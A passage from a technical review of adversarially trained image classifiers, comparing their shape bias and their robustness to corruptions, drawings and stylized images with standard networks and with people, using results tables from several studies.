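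Reznik and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatch to the limited scope of adversarial training. Adversarial training requires a model's answer to stay stable within a small distance of each training image, but it doesn't directly constrain where the boundary between two classes lies further away. A model can meet that requirement and still combine an object's features very differently from the way people do.

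### Training on a developmental visual diet

Human vision develops slowly, and newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated this development during training. They combined published measurements of vision from birth to age 25 into a schedule that gradually made the training images sharper, more colourful and richer in faint detail. They tested the models only on full-quality images.

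Blur stood in for poor acuity, and mixing each image with a grey copy reduced its colour. For contrast, the method removed every wave whose power was below an age-dependent threshold:

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here, t is the simulated age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave in the image, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age as a fraction of the adult level. The settings β and λ control how strict the threshold is at birth and how quickly it falls. With β at 0.0001 and $C_t$ near zero, a simulated newborn loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power.

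On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, a standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34%. The version of the diet that most favoured shape raised this to 90%, within the human range of 90% to 97%. A milder version reached 70% and also raised ordinary accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. Robust ResNet-50s reach about the same shape bias only with large perturbation budgets, which lower their ImageNet accuracy by nearly 20 points.

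Lu and colleagues also compared their models with an adversarially trained one. Its shape bias was lower than that of the models trained on any version of the diet, and well below the human range. They also examined the models' internal responses to pictures in which the layout of a scene forms an abstract shape, such as a cat hidden in a view of a city. The adversarially trained model grouped the pictures mainly by scene, as the standard network did, while the diet-trained models grouped them by shape. The evidence for this grouping is qualitative because it comes from two-dimensional maps of much more complex responses.

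A network with a high shape bias can also miss these hidden shapes. A network trained on stylized images named the shape in 14.3% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for the standard ResNet-50 and 36.2% for the diet-trained model that most favoured shape. This agrees with the visual anagram tests, in which shape bias could rise without a matching improvement in configural shape.

Most of the diet's effect on shape bias came from contrast. Simulating only the development of contrast sensitivity raised shape bias from 34% to 73%, while blur alone raised it to 41%. The contrast step removes faint waves at any frequency, and adversarial training also discourages reliance on faint patterns in the linear case. The two methods may therefore produce a preference for shape partly in the same way, although Lu and colleagues did not test this.

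The diet cannot replace adversarial training as a defense against strong attacks. It raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 11% to 39%, but the attack's L-infinity budget was only 0.001, about a sixteenth of the usual 4/255. The adversarially trained models did better against these attacks, while the diet-trained models withstood random noise and most other image damage at least as well.

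## Why do these models still fail on common image corruptions?

Adversarial training prepares a model for small, scattered pixel changes, which are unlike most common corruptions. Adversarially trained models often do better than standard models on noise and some kinds of blur, but much worse on fog and low contrast. Spatial frequency explains the improvement on noise and blur better than it explains the decline on fog and low contrast.

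Gavrikov and colleagues tested people and networks on the same altered photographs from 16 everyday classes. The table shows accuracy averaged across several strengths of each alteration, excluding strengths at which people scored 20% or less. Eidolon images are pictures that have been scrambled locally. The robust network was trained with an L2 epsilon of 3.

| Alteration | People | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
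|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 66% | 84% | 32% |
| Uniform noise | 55% | 38% | 26% |
| Rotation | 85% | 74% | 64% |
| High-pass filter | 46% | 34% | 26% |
| Low-pass filter | 56% | 39% | 40% |
| False colours | 89% | 96% | 91% |
| Eidolon I | 61% | 49% | 66% |

How robust models compare with people depends on the corruption. On the eidolon images, the robust network scores 17 points higher than the standard one and slightly higher than people. It loses the most accuracy on low-contrast images, where the standard network scores 18 points above people and the robust one 34 points below them. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on these images by 44 to 54 points in all four architectures that had a standard version for comparison, including a transformer.

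The low-pass result is surprisingly weak for models that rely on low frequencies. Compared with their standard versions, the robust ResNet-50 scored one point higher on these images and the robust ResNet-18 scored slightly lower.

### Gains on noise and losses on fog

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain ordinary test images corrupted in about 15 ways, each at five severities. Yin and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C to test whether a corruption's frequencies predict how a robust model performs on it. They subtracted each original image from its corrupted copy and measured how much of the difference was at high frequencies. Noise changes many high frequencies and blur removes them, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change low ones.

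They expected a model that relies on low frequencies to do well on the first group and badly on the second. To check this, they trained a network without adversarial examples but with a fixed low-pass filter in front of it, which kept only waves of up to seven cycles in each direction.

| CIFAR-10 images | Standard | Robust | Low-pass filter in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
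| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

The filtered network shows the same broad pattern as the robust one. This is good evidence that reliance on low frequencies can produce the trade-off, because the filter changes the frequencies the network receives without adding adversarial training. Conversely, a mild high-pass filter raised a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 57% to 65% on fog and from 44% to 49% on contrast.

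The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the severity of the corruption. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports results for each severity on CIFAR-10-C. With the mildest reduction in contrast, accuracy was 94.7% for the standard network and 86.7% for the robust one, a gap about as large as the one on unaltered images. With the most severe reduction, accuracy fell to 85.66% for the standard network and 55.29% for the robust one. The gap also grew with fog, from 8 points at the mildest setting to 32 at the most severe.

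The measured loss on contrast also depends heavily on the choice of standard network. The robust network averages 77.0% in both studies, but the standard network averages 92% in the earlier study and 82% in Yin and colleagues' table, so the average loss is either 15 points or 5.

The choice of summary score can even reverse the verdict on adversarial training. A common alternative to average accuracy is the mean corruption error, which compares a model's errors with those of a baseline model:

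$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

Here $E_{k,s}$ is the error rate on corruption k at severity s, f is the model and $f_0$ the baseline. The baseline is the standard network, which scores 100. Yin and colleagues' robust network scored 108, which is worse, although its average accuracy was higher. The measure gives extra weight to losses on corruptions where the baseline's error is low. On fog, error rose from 10% for the standard network to 27% for the robust one, a ratio of 2.7, while on shot noise it fell from 32% to 17%, a ratio of 0.5.

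### Where the frequency explanation breaks down

If frequency were all that mattered, training on noise with the same spectrum as fog should help a network recognise foggy images. Yin and colleagues tried this with noise of the form

$$\sum_{i,j}\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)\,U_{i,j}$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave and $\sigma_{i,j}$ matches the typical strength of that wave in the fog corruption. The noise therefore has the same average strength as fog at every frequency, but it is random and doesn't look like fog.

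Training on it made the network more resistant to single low-frequency waves but worse on fog at every severity. Accuracy fell from 96% to 91% on the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% on the heaviest. Resistance to low-frequency noise therefore does not guarantee resistance to low-frequency corruptions such as fog.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Li and colleagues point to fog's spatial structure, which its spectrum doesn't capture.

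Contrast shows why structure matters. Suppose a corruption keeps a fraction c of an image's contrast around its average brightness m. The corrupted image is m + c(X − m), so the change is

$$C(X)-X=-(1-c)(X-m)$$

Lowering an image's contrast is equivalent to adding a fainter negative of the image to itself. This change is mostly low-frequency only because most of the image's own energy is at low frequencies. It weakens every frequency in the same proportion, so a model that relies on coarse structure still receives that structure, only fainter. Random noise with the same spectrum would instead add a new pattern on top of the image.

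In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) found that training on real contrast changes carries over to other corruptions. They took a network already trained on varied image alterations and trained it further on images with altered contrast. The network improved on fog, frost and brightness, and its error on unaltered images stayed at 11.8%. Models can therefore learn to handle low-frequency corruptions, at least when the training images keep their structure.

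### Choosing a budget for corruptions

Most studies test robust models whose developers chose the perturbation budget to resist attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) instead looked for the budget that works best on corruptions. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a single-step attack, which is reliable at small budgets. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for some of their L2 budgets.

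| Corruption | None | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

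Average accuracy is highest at an L2 budget of 0.1, a fifth of the 0.5 that researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10. A smaller L-infinity budget also works better. Accuracy was 82.7% at 1/255 but 73.8% at the usual 8/255, slightly below the standard network. The best L2 budget also depends on the corruption. For example, it is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

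Adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions even at the smallest perturbation budget, and accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.1, the network loses 11 points on fog and 13 on contrast but only 1.5 on unaltered images, so lower accuracy on unaltered images can't explain the drop.

It may seem odd that such a small budget helps at all, since the corruptions are so much larger. The most severe Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an average L2 size of 5.34, more than fifty times the best budget. But random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same size. In a linear classifier with weights w, noise of total size r typically shifts the margin by

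$$\frac{r\,\lVert w\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where d is the number of pixel values, whereas an attack of size ε shifts it by ε‖w‖₂. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the square root of that is about 55. By this estimate, the most severe noise does about as much damage as an attack of size 0.1. Deep networks aren't linear, so the close match with the best budget is partly luck, but the calculation shows why a budget needn't be as large as the noise.

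The same reasoning doesn't apply to fog or contrast, because those changes aren't random. The loss on contrast may occur because robust models learn to disregard faint differences. Lowering a photograph's contrast to 5% squeezes its 255 brightness levels into about 13. A model trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 is trained to ignore changes of 4 levels, so it might ignore much of the picture.

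The evidence for this inference is mixed. It fits the steady decline in Kireev and colleagues' table as the budget grows. It fits less well with the four-point loss at a budget of 0.01, because that budget amounts to about a twentieth of a brightness level per value if spread evenly. But that loss may be partly chance, since two standard networks in other studies differed by ten points on contrast. Zhang and Zhu's saturation test doesn't support the inference, because robust and standard networks did about equally well when pixel values moved towards mid-grey. However, that change left pure black and white unaltered, so it differs from an even loss of contrast.

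### Why do CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C give different results?

Li and colleagues found that all seven of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models beat the standard models on CIFAR-10-C, but both of their adversarially trained ImageNet models did worse than the standard one on ImageNet-C. The researchers suggest that the ImageNet models were too inaccurate on ordinary images for a fair comparison, and that these models couldn't withstand changes as large as the corruptions.

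These models fail on corrupted images partly because they are less accurate even on ordinary ones. Saikia and colleagues list an error of 46.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 23.9% for a standard one. A model that misclassifies nearly half of uncorrupted photographs is unlikely to do well on corrupted ones.

Chen and colleagues removed most of this disadvantage by testing each pair of networks only on corrupted versions of photographs that both had classified correctly. Each cell shows the standard network's accuracy, then the accuracy of the robust network, which was trained at L2 epsilon 3. The noise column averages accuracy over three kinds of noise.

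| Network | Noise | Glass blur | JPEG compression | Fog | Contrast | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 10.1 → 53.7 | 22.5 → 42.9 | 72.7 → 87.5 | 27.7 → 1.6 | 18.1 → 1.9 | 35.1 → 44.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 49.7 → 25.3 | 22.4 → 42.8 | 80.7 → 83.9 | 65.2 → 12.0 | 79.0 → 22.3 | 58.3 → 38.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.2 → 39.5 | 24.9 → 50.9 | 82.7 → 86.6 | 64.5 → 3.7 | 61.5 → 3.4 | 56.9 → 48.8 |

For ResNet-50, the overall loss comes almost entirely from fog and contrast. On the other 13 corruptions, the standard network averages 56% and the robust one 55%. GoogLeNet's loss is broader, and its robust version still trails by 14 points when fog and contrast are excluded. Unlike the other networks, AlexNet improves on ImageNet-C overall when adversarially trained, but almost entirely because of noise, on which the standard version did very poorly. On the 12 corruptions other than noise, the two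 versions of AlexNet average 41% and 43%.

Using only the shared set of photographs doesn't make the comparison completely fair. The robust ResNet-50 correctly classifies 58% of ImageNet photographs, and the shared set contains 55% of all ImageNet photographs, so it includes nearly all the ones the robust network only just gets right. It leaves out more than a quarter of those the standard network gets right, probably including many of the harder ones. Slight corruption could therefore make the robust network misclassify photographs in the set more easily than the standard network.

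Kireev and colleagues provide better evidence of how much ordinary accuracy matters. They tuned the budget on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and their best L2 model lost only 0.3 points of accuracy on unaltered photographs. Its accuracy on corrupted photographs rose by 0.9 points, from 47.5% to 48.4%, compared with almost 9 points on CIFAR-10. Avoiding a loss of ordinary accuracy thus keeps adversarial training from reducing accuracy on corrupted images, but doesn't produce the large gain seen on small images.

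Li and colleagues also suggest that the budgets are too small for the corruptions, but this has less support. If it were right, larger budgets should improve accuracy on fog and contrast, but on CIFAR-10 they reduce it on both. It also doesn't explain the poor results on noise. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel value, which by the linear estimate does about as much damage as an L2 attack of size 0.08. The robust networks were trained against attacks almost forty times larger.

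Li and colleagues suspect that some robust features of larger photographs aren't low-frequency. If so, giving up fine detail would also hurt performance more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

File compression can also affect the comparison. The released ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, and compression degrades them further. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* compares a standard network with one trained on random noise. On uncompressed images with medium fog, accuracy was 59.5% for the standard network and 53.8% for the noise-trained one. On the compressed files, both scored about 51%, because compression hurt the standard network more. Robust models also tolerate JPEG compression well, so the released files may understate how much worse they do on fog than standard models.

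### Why do the noise results disagree?

Noise is the easiest corruption for robust models on CIFAR-10, as expected. But Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with uniform noise by 12 to 16 points in every architecture they could compare.

These images may also have been low in contrast, like those in Subramanian and colleagues' masking study, though Gavrikov and colleagues don't say. If they were, the robust models' weakness on low-contrast images could account for much or all of the loss.

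Reduced contrast can't account for every disagreement, because the robust GoogLeNet also did much worse on ImageNet-C, where noise and reduced contrast are separate corruptions. For ResNet-50, the effect depended on the kind of noise, with adversarial training lowering accuracy by 12 points on Gaussian noise but raising it by 2 on shot noise. Training directly on Gaussian noise raised Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 45% to 70% on that corruption, so the architecture itself is not the obstacle. Robust ImageNet models therefore seem to be less reliable against noise than the CIFAR-10 results suggest, and no study here isolates the reason.

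### Handling both kinds of corruption

Data augmentation can avoid this trade-off. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, but left out the brightness and contrast changes. The network scored 95% on both fog and contrast and averaged 86% across all corruptions. It did worse than the standard network only on pixelated images.

Saikia and colleagues instead combined two networks with opposite strengths and averaged their predictions. They trained one for high-frequency corruptions, using blurred and noisy images and an extra penalty on rough responses in the first layer:

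$$L = L_{CE}+\lambda\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}\left(|F_{c,i,j+1}-F_{c,i,j}|+|F_{c,i+1,j}-F_{c,i,j}|\right)$$

$L_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $F_{c,i,j}$ is the response of filter c at position (i, j), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other network was trained on images with altered contrast.

On ImageNet-100, the penalty alone lowered the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, but it raised the error on ordinary images from 11.8% to 14.8% and worsened performance on low-frequency corruptions. Smoothing a network's first layer can thus produce much the same trade-off as adversarial training, which also makes first-layer filters smoother.

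On the full ImageNet-C, the pair had a mean corruption error of 47.9, relative to an AlexNet baseline. Two networks trained the same way on varied image alterations scored 51.9 together, and a standard ResNet-50 scored 76.7. The pair also made fewer errors on ordinary photographs than both of these comparisons. On vehicles and other road users photographed in real fog, its error was 17.7%, compared with 26.3% for a network with standard training. Neither network in the pair was adversarially trained. Chen and colleagues proposed combining a standard network with a robust one but didn't test the idea.

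Adversarial training can still improve other methods. Kireev and colleagues developed a version that alters the responses of several layers as well as the pixels. Adding it to AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.3% to 61.1% on ImageNet-100. Models trained with this version alone were still weak on fog and contrast.

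Networks modelled on biological vision may avoid that weakness. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) found that adversarially trained models did well on noise but failed on fog and contrast, while the biologically inspired models did well on all three. A network with feedback connections that reconstruct and correct its responses did best on fog.

More recent changes to adversarial training have brought only small gains. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compared several versions on CIFAR-10-C. Its own method had the highest average accuracy, but only by 0.57% over ordinary adversarial training, which came second. Because the averages combine 19 corruptions, a method could have the highest average without doing any better on fog or contrast.

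## Why do they still fall short on stylized images and line drawings?

Robust models rely on shape, but they often don't do well on images that contain little else, because adversarial training mainly changes which cue a model uses and does less to improve shape recognition. They remain far behind people on line drawings but come close on stylized images, which people also find hard.

Gavrikov and colleagues tested networks on four kinds of image that lack the usual texture and compared their answers with the human answers that Geirhos and colleagues had collected. All four sets use the same 16 everyday classes. Software traced the edge drawings from photographs, while the sketches were collected separately. In the table, the robust ResNet-50 was trained at L2 epsilon 3, and the robust XCiT-S12, a transformer, was trained at L-infinity epsilon 4/255.

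| Images | People | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust | XCiT-S12, standard | XCiT-S12, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge drawings | 87% | 24% | 26% | 38% | 32% |
| Sketches | 92% | 61% | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 48% | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| Stylized | 47% | 34% | 42% | 58% | 49% |

On stylized images, the robust ResNet-50 scored only five points below people, who named fewer than half of the objects. Adversarial training raised the scores of the three convolutional networks by 4 to 10 points, but it removed most of the standard XCiT-S12's 11-point lead over people. The robust networks still misclassified most of the images, as in the stylized tests by Zhang and Zhu and by Chen and colleagues.

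The gain is clearer on silhouettes, where adversarial training closed almost half of the gap between ResNet-50 and people. It helped stronger networks less. L2 training raised the score by 19 points for ResNet-18, 12 for ResNet-50 and 3 for the wide ResNet-50.

The standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 are both more than 60 percentage points behind people on edge drawings and about 30 points behind on sketches. The percentages for edge drawings fit a set of 160 images, which would put the adversarially trained network ahead of the standard one by three drawings. Since standard networks have nearly the same gaps, side effects of adversarial training can't be the main cause of the shortfall.

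### Preferring shape and recognising it

A network classifies a cue-conflict image by whichever cue provides stronger evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cat with elephant skin gives a standard network 2 units of shape evidence for "cat" and 3 units of texture evidence for "elephant", so the network classifies it as an elephant. If adversarial training cuts the texture evidence to 1 unit and leaves the shape evidence unchanged, the network classifies the image as a cat, and its shape bias rises. But a line drawing of a cat still provides only 2 units of evidence, so the network is no better at recognising it.

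A real network's preference for shape over texture also doesn't always match how well it recognizes objects by shape. *The Shape of Events* tested several versions of ResNet-34 on sketches and silhouettes, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. The sketches came from ImageNet-Sketch, a dataset introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). The dataset has 50 images for each class, found by searching the web for "sketch of" and the class name.

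| Training | Shape bias | Photographs | Sketches | Edge drawings | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.2% | 73.9% | 23.7% | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 8/255 | 57.2% | 66.0% | 21.3% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Stylized and ordinary photographs | 42.8% | 72.2% | 30.8% | 25.8% | 5.4% |
| Imitating an edge-trained network | 27.0% | 71.1% | 27.9% | not reported | not reported |

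The robust network has the highest shape bias but the lowest scores on sketches and edge drawings. The network in the last row was trained partly to imitate another network trained only on edge drawings. Its sketch accuracy rose by four points, while its shape bias stayed close to the standard network's. These results are direct evidence that a strong preference for shape is neither sufficient for recognising drawings well nor necessary for improving on them.

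Training on drawings can also increase a model's preference for shape. In *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained on line drawings and then on colour images classified images by shape more often than one trained only on colour images. Adversarial training produces this preference without using drawings.

The silhouette scores in the table are consistent with the gains that Gavrikov and colleagues found. An outline may be enough to identify a dog but not its breed, so all the networks score close to zero with 1,000 classes. A disagreement over black-and-white images is harder to explain. In *The Shape of Events*, adversarial training lowered accuracy on photographs reduced to pure black and white from 41% to 30%, whereas Chen and colleagues found a large gain for ResNet-50. The two studies used different budgets and chose and converted their photographs differently.

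### Lost accuracy and thin lines

Robust models might do badly on drawings just because they are less accurate on everything. We can check this with results from Gavrikov and Keuper, who tested Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s on ordinary photographs, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and a set of stylized images with 16 classes. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 classes.

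| Training budget | Shape bias | Photographs | Sketches | Renditions | Stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 75.8% | 23.5% | 35.8% | 34.4% |
| L2, 0.25 | 34% | 74.1% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 40.9% |
| L2, 1 | 48% | 70.4% | 23.7% | 39.0% | 44.1% |
| L2, 3 | 65% | 62.8% | 20.9% | 37.0% | 41.8% |
| L2, 5 | 69% | 56.1% | 17.2% | 33.1% | 39.0% |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 45% | 72.0% | 24.5% | 41.0% | 44.0% |
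| L-infinity, 4/255 | 62% | 63.9% | 21.9% | 38.9% | 43.3% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 72% | 54.5% | 18.6% | 34.8% | 40.0% |

Sketch accuracy rises slightly at small budgets, then falls below the standard network's at larger ones, even though shape bias keeps rising. Sketch accuracy stays between 31% and 34% of photograph accuracy throughout, so the loss of accuracy on photographs can account for nearly all of the decline at large budgets. It can't account for the gap between the models and people, because the standard network has no such loss and still does badly on sketches.

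In *The Shape of Events*, the standard and robust networks' accuracy on sketches is 32% of their accuracy on photographs. For edge drawings, the proportion is 15% for the standard network and 7% for the robust one, so the robust network has some further difficulty with edge drawings.

Robust models may struggle with line drawings because the lines are thin. A line one or two pixels wide has much of its energy at high frequencies, which robust models largely make little use of, whereas a silhouette has most of its energy at low ones. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the spectra of edge drawings and photographs differed most at high frequencies. This would explain why their robust ResNet-50 improved on silhouettes but hardly at all on edge drawings, and why most of the robust models in Kim and colleagues' test were slightly worse at recognising white contours.

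The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since none of these studies varied line thickness. One result contradicts it, because adversarial training at L2 epsilon 3 raised ResNet-18's score on edge drawings from 18% to 28%. Thin lines can also explain only a difference between robust and standard networks, yet standard networks, which use much more fine detail, do almost as badly on these drawings.

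Missing colour may also contribute. When *The Shape of Events* converted ordinary photographs to greyscale, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.5% for the standard network and from 66.0% to 49.5% for the robust one. The study suggests that a network that relies less on texture may rely more on colour, which edge drawings lack. But on sketches, the robust network kept the same share of its accuracy as the standard one, so colour probably matters less for sketches.

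### Unfamiliar styles

The large gap that standard and robust networks share is simpler to explain, because neither kind of training includes images that look like drawings. Turning a mid-grey pixel white, as a drawing on white paper might require, changes it by about 127 brightness levels, while the usual L-infinity budget allows only 4. Adversarial training therefore teaches a network to tolerate small changes to a photograph but gives it no examples of the same object in another style.

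The evidence for this is more direct, because researchers have changed the style of training images and measured the effect on drawings. In *The Shape of Events*, adding stylized photographs more than doubled accuracy on edge drawings. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) passed training images through random filters, which changed their textures but kept their larger shapes. This raised AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 10.3% to 18.1%, about the same as with stylized training.

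A standard network may already detect much of the shape information it needs. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) froze the filters of a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary photographs from 20 classes. They then used stylized images to retrain only the numbers in its normalization layers that scale and shift the filters' responses. Accuracy on stylized images rose from 42% to 68%, and the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images rose from 63 to 130.

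The filters stayed the same, so the network must have gained accuracy by using its existing features better. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that ordinary training produces shape features but gives them little weight. They didn't try the experiment on a robust network, but if it worked there too, the poor scores on stylized images would be due more to unsuitable weights than to an inability to detect shape.

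### Does more shape bias bring better generalisation?

The idea that shape bias improves generalisation comes largely from Geirhos and colleagues, who found that training on stylized images increased both shape bias and resistance to many kinds of image damage. They also trained a network, Shape-ResNet, on stylized and ordinary photographs together, then on ordinary ones alone, and found it slightly more accurate than a standard network on ordinary photographs. But Gavrikov and Keuper measured its shape bias at 20%, compared with 21% for the standard network, so a stronger preference for shape can't explain its higher accuracy.

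Gavrikov and Keuper looked for a broader relationship in 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. They grouped their tests into four kinds:

- ordinary photographs, from ImageNet and two related test sets
- photographs with corruptions, along with unaltered photographs that networks find unusually hard
- images that show objects in other styles, namely sketches, renditions and stylized images
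- photographs altered by an attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.5/255.

They then calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 when two measures put the networks in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Each cell gives the correlation for all 48 networks, then for the 15 in the adversarial training series (including one trained with a budget of zero), then for the other 33. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

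| Test | Shape bias | Low-pass accuracy | High-pass accuracy | Critical-band width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | −0.76 / −0.98 / −0.60 | – / −0.99 / – | 0.65 / 0.81 / 0.40 | −0.72 / −0.72 / −0.57 |
| Corrupted or hard photographs | −0.53 / −0.91 / – | – / −0.91 / 0.48 | 0.79 / 0.75 / 0.61 | −0.76 / −0.62 / −0.54 |
| Other styles | – / – / 0.41 | 0.29 / – / 0.61 | 0.53 / – / 0.59 | −0.31 / – / – |
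| Attacks | 0.47 / – / – | 0.73 / – / 0.53 | −0.40 / −0.59 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.65 / – |

Across the 48 networks, no measure correlates with better results on all four kinds of test. Networks with a higher shape bias tend to be less accurate on ordinary photographs, and shape bias has no significant overall correlation with accuracy on images in other styles. Accuracy on high-pass images has the most consistent positive correlations with test results, except under adversarial attack. But even the best network recognised few high-pass images, and Gavrikov and Keuper warn that some of the benefit may come from accidental regularities in the datasets.

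The correlations among robust models are hard to interpret because a larger perturbation budget both raises shape bias and lowers ordinary accuracy. This is enough to produce a correlation of −0.98 between the two even if neither affects the other. Rank correlation also misses relationships that rise and then fall. For example, robust models' performance on other styles and under attack peaked at a shape bias of around 50%.

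Networks with similar shape biases can differ greatly on drawings. Training on images with random noise gave a shape bias of 51% and a sketch accuracy of 20.0%. Adversarial training at L2 epsilon 1 gave 48% and 23.7%, and combining two methods that distort the training images gave 52% and 32.6%. A network trained with a modern recipe had a shape bias of only 19% but scored 31.2% on sketches, higher than any of the adversarially robust models.

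Gavrikov and Keuper also tested whether weakness on low-contrast images explains why robust models had such wide bands under critical-band masking. To correct for this weakness, they divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on the low-contrast images without noise. The band was still wider in robust models, at 7.5 octaves for L2 epsilon 3 compared with 5.7 for the standard network, so this weakness doesn't explain all of the widening. The estimates are rough, though. Several networks have identical widths, and some widths exceed the seven octaves that the original test covered.

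### Separating shape bias from stylized training

Mummadi and colleagues tested whether shape bias or some other effect of stylized training makes a network more robust, which correlations can't show. They trained networks on different combinations of photographs, edge maps and painting styles. An edge map contains an object's contours without its texture, so training on edge maps should encourage a network to use shape without adding variety of style.

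Each ResNet-18 trained first on one kind of image, then on that kind together with ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences in that accuracy can't explain the results. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and how many by texture, along with its average accuracy on 15 common corruptions.

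| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Training on the blended images gave the highest accuracy, with far fewer shape answers. Stylizing photographs with other photographs worked almost as well as stylizing them with paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylized training works because it varies the appearance of images that still resemble photographs, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

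The study reports that training on edge maps produces a stronger shape bias than training on stylized photographs. This is true when shape bias is measured by the number of shape answers, but by the usual ratio, stylized training scores higher (94% versus 75%). Its conclusion about robustness holds under either measure, because the network trained on edge maps is no more robust than the standard network despite having over three times its ratio. The study included no adversarially trained networks, so it tests the general claim about shape bias but not the role of shape bias in robust models.

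*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila, 2024) argues that networks learn little about partly hidden objects from edge maps and that Mummadi and colleagues tested too few kinds of corruption. The second criticism is weak because Mummadi and colleagues' average covers 15 corruptions, including weather effects. Golpayegani and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes with 39 alterations and tested them on the 17 image sets that Gavrikov and colleagues used.

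They also found no general benefit from shape bias. Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on the five sets that change an image's style but worse on the 12 that add noise, blur or other damage. One of the five style sets consists of the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias, so part of the gain on styles follows from how shape bias is measured. Some alterations to the training images improved accuracy on both groups. Shifting the images sideways, for example, raised it from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style sets and from 43.0% to 46.8% on the others.

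Training a network to use both cues may work better than favouring one. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, combined the shape of one training image with the texture of another and gave the result a mixed label:

$$\tilde{y}=\gamma y_s+(1-\gamma)y_t$$

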